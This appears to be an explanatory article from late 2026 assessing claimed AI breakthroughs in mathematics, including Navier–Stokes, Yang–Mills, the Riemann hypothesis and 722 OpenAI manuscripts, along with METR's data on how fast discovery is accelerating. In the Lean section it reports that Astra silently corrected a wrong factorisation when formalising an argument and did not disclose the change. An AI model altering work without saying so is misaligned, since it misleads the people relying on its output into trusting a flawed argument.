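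The result is narrower than the headlines suggested. In OpenAI's solution, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. The official problem allows such a force in the versions that ask for a disproof, but mathematicians had also spent decades on the case without one. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) calls this a controversial loophole. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

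The independence of the discovery is also disputed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and Codex. They built on several years of work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI started its own effort after hearing rumours that turned out to be about Alpöge and Buckmaster. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster, who asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on his and Alpöge's Codex sessions and says he got no answer.

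OpenAI replies that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this unlikely. Even if no data leaked, the rumour was useful because it suggested that a problem people had failed to solve for decades might now be solvable, and choosing such a problem is a large part of research.

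### What a Lean proof does and does not settle

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) says the Navier–Stokes result would be by far the most important proof an AI model has found, if it survives further scrutiny. Mathematicians immediately had some confidence in it because Lean had accepted it. But Lean checked only the code, not the 166-page paper that OpenAI published alongside it.

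*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the written proof with the Lean code and finds that they do not match. For example, one lemma in the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives, but the closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is a weaker statement, and its proof is different. The two also give different bounds on the effect of pressure and reach them by different arguments.

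They illustrate this with a school-level example. Someone wants to prove that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, but wrongly factorises it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². When asked to put this argument into Lean, Astra corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid proof. Lean accepted the proof even though the original argument was wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues don't say whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem. The answer is therefore probably right, but mathematicians who want to learn from the paper can't rely on the Lean check as evidence that the paper is correct.

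A person also has to check that the statement at the top of the Lean file is the problem mathematicians meant. This is quite easy for many Erdős problems, which take a few lines to state, but much harder for a problem from physics.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. If each family answers one problem, the model produced something worth publishing for about one problem in eleven. The average result used as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, far less than Navier–Stokes took.

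International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some major claims. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many computing problems. Another is a solution to the free group factor problem, which dates from the 1940s. Neither had outside confirmation when the manuscripts appeared.

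Errors turned up within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

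Seventeen corrections or withdrawals among 722 manuscripts is a low rate, but it includes only the errors found so far. About 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

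Others found the papers hard to use. Infobae quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, who called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release began a new era in mathematics. The two opinions are compatible, since a badly written proof can still be correct.

### Yang–Mills, Riemann and other recent claims

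The claims grew larger in October and November 2026, and the checking fell further behind. The table gives the position in late November.

| Claim | Announced | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| The Kakeya conjecture, about turning a needle in as little space as possible, holds in every dimension | 26 October, by OpenAI | The model's full output |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem, is false | 26 October, by OpenAI | The model's full output |
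| Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles, is mathematically sound | 26 October, by OpenAI | About a million lines of Lean, but not the written proof |
| The Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, is true | 20 November, by Alpöge with Claude | A Lean proof and a four-page note |
| Navier–Stokes flows can break down with no outside force | 20 November, by Alpöge and Buckmaster | A 79-page paper that relies on an unpublished numerical certificate |

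The Yang–Mills result covers half of a Millennium problem. A committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI checked that the Lean statement matched the real problem, and said on 10 November that it was satisfied. The committee also said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports.

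This case is unusually good evidence that research lacks skilled people more than it lacks ideas. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. On his account, AI supplied the labour that Balaban's programme lacked. He thinks the other half of the problem, the mass gap, has no such starting point and is probably far from a solution.

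Alpöge describes a larger part for Claude in the Riemann proof. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, and he admits he is not yet expert in those parts of the argument. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician quoted in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, was 98 or 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct.

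It is unclear how far outsiders have checked the proof. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified it. The newspaper's other article says that nobody outside the two teams had yet reported confirming that either formal statement matches the real problem. The articles could both be right if the specialists checked only that the code passes.

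### Biology and AI safety

There is much less evidence that AI has solved problems whose answers must be checked by experiment. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. According to *The New York Times*' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, people had done much of the work before Claude began, and Claude was more a collaborator than an independent discoverer. AlphaFold remains much stronger evidence of what AI can do in biology, because laboratories can compare its predictions with measured protein structures.

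Automated researchers reportedly mitigated ten alignment failures in August 2026. This kind of safety work suits AI because a mitigation is quick to check when a test for the failure already exists. The result is weaker evidence that AI can mitigate failures nobody has yet learned to detect.

### Has discovery as a whole sped up?

A list of successes can't show whether the total rate of discovery has changed, because people might have made the same discoveries anyway. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) therefore compares discovery rates before and after January 2026 in three areas. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

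The clearest change is in computer security, where people and AI systems search for vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use). The last column of the table shows METR's counts for part of 2026, converted to a yearly rate.

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | Vulnerabilities in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8.3 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 10.9 times |
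| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

AI's share of the credit varies widely. In the records, AI is credited with finding 18 of the 39 OpenSSL vulnerabilities, with good evidence, but only 1.3 per cent of Microsoft's. Many of the cURL flaws linked to AI are minor, but serious flaws have increased too. Epoch AI (2026) counted around 1,550 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities from major organisations in June, more than three times the highest monthly count before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

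In the first half of 2026, the number of known vulnerabilities rose by 45 per cent compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers exploited rose by only 10 per cent. Attackers may need more time, since they often exploit a flaw months or years after it becomes public.

METR found some acceleration in mathematics but thought it hard to measure. Mathematicians posted 743 combinatorics preprints in July, up from 377 in January, though more papers need not mean more discoveries. Progress on established lists of open problems is better evidence. People solved just under two problems a year from the mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 between 2019 and 2025. AI helped solve one more in 2026 and half of another. Alpöge and Claude also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem on a well-known list from 1998. METR wrote its note in August, before the Navier–Stokes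 result and the 722 manuscripts, so the acceleration is probably larger now.

In software development, as at Anthropic, activity has grown faster than useful results. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match. The extra code may include more attempts at the same product, or work that other people still have to review.

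AI does well in some fields partly because its results there are easy to check. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that where progress is easy to verify, agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. Researchers can confirm a security flaw by running an attack that exploits it, or a proof by checking it in Lean. The pattern may look stronger than it is, though, because discoveries are also easiest to count in these fields.

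### Little of this has fed back into AI

These mathematical results are good evidence for the fifth claim of the singularity account, that very capable AI could solve problems people cannot, but they provide little evidence about whether AI can improve itself. Finding them did not make the models better at AI research, and a proof about fluids or prime numbers does not make the next model cheaper or more capable. OpenAI did switch its Navier–Stokes agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through, but that training had begun before the agents started work.

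The third area in METR's note is more relevant. METR collected historical records for seven problems in which people try to make algorithms more efficient, and found no clear acceleration in any of them. Two concern training AI. In the nanoGPT speedrun, competitors try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. AI has made five credited contributions, which account for a fairly small share of the progress. In a similar contest for an image-recognition program, an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23 per cent, but people had made improvements of that size before.

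Anyone can check a record in these contests with a short training run, so quick checking alone is not enough for AI to speed up a field. METR calls the result something of a puzzle, because another team had reported that AI improved on the best known answers to all five optimisation problems it tried, at trivial cost.

METR suggests several explanations. People may have spent far more on AI searches for vulnerabilities than on searches for better algorithms, or the remaining algorithmic problems may be harder for AI. The companies may also be keeping improvements secret. The last explanation became more plausible in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic has also limited how much its public Claude Fable 5 model helps with developing advanced language models, so outsiders competing in a speedrun may get less help from AI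 than Anthropic's researchers.
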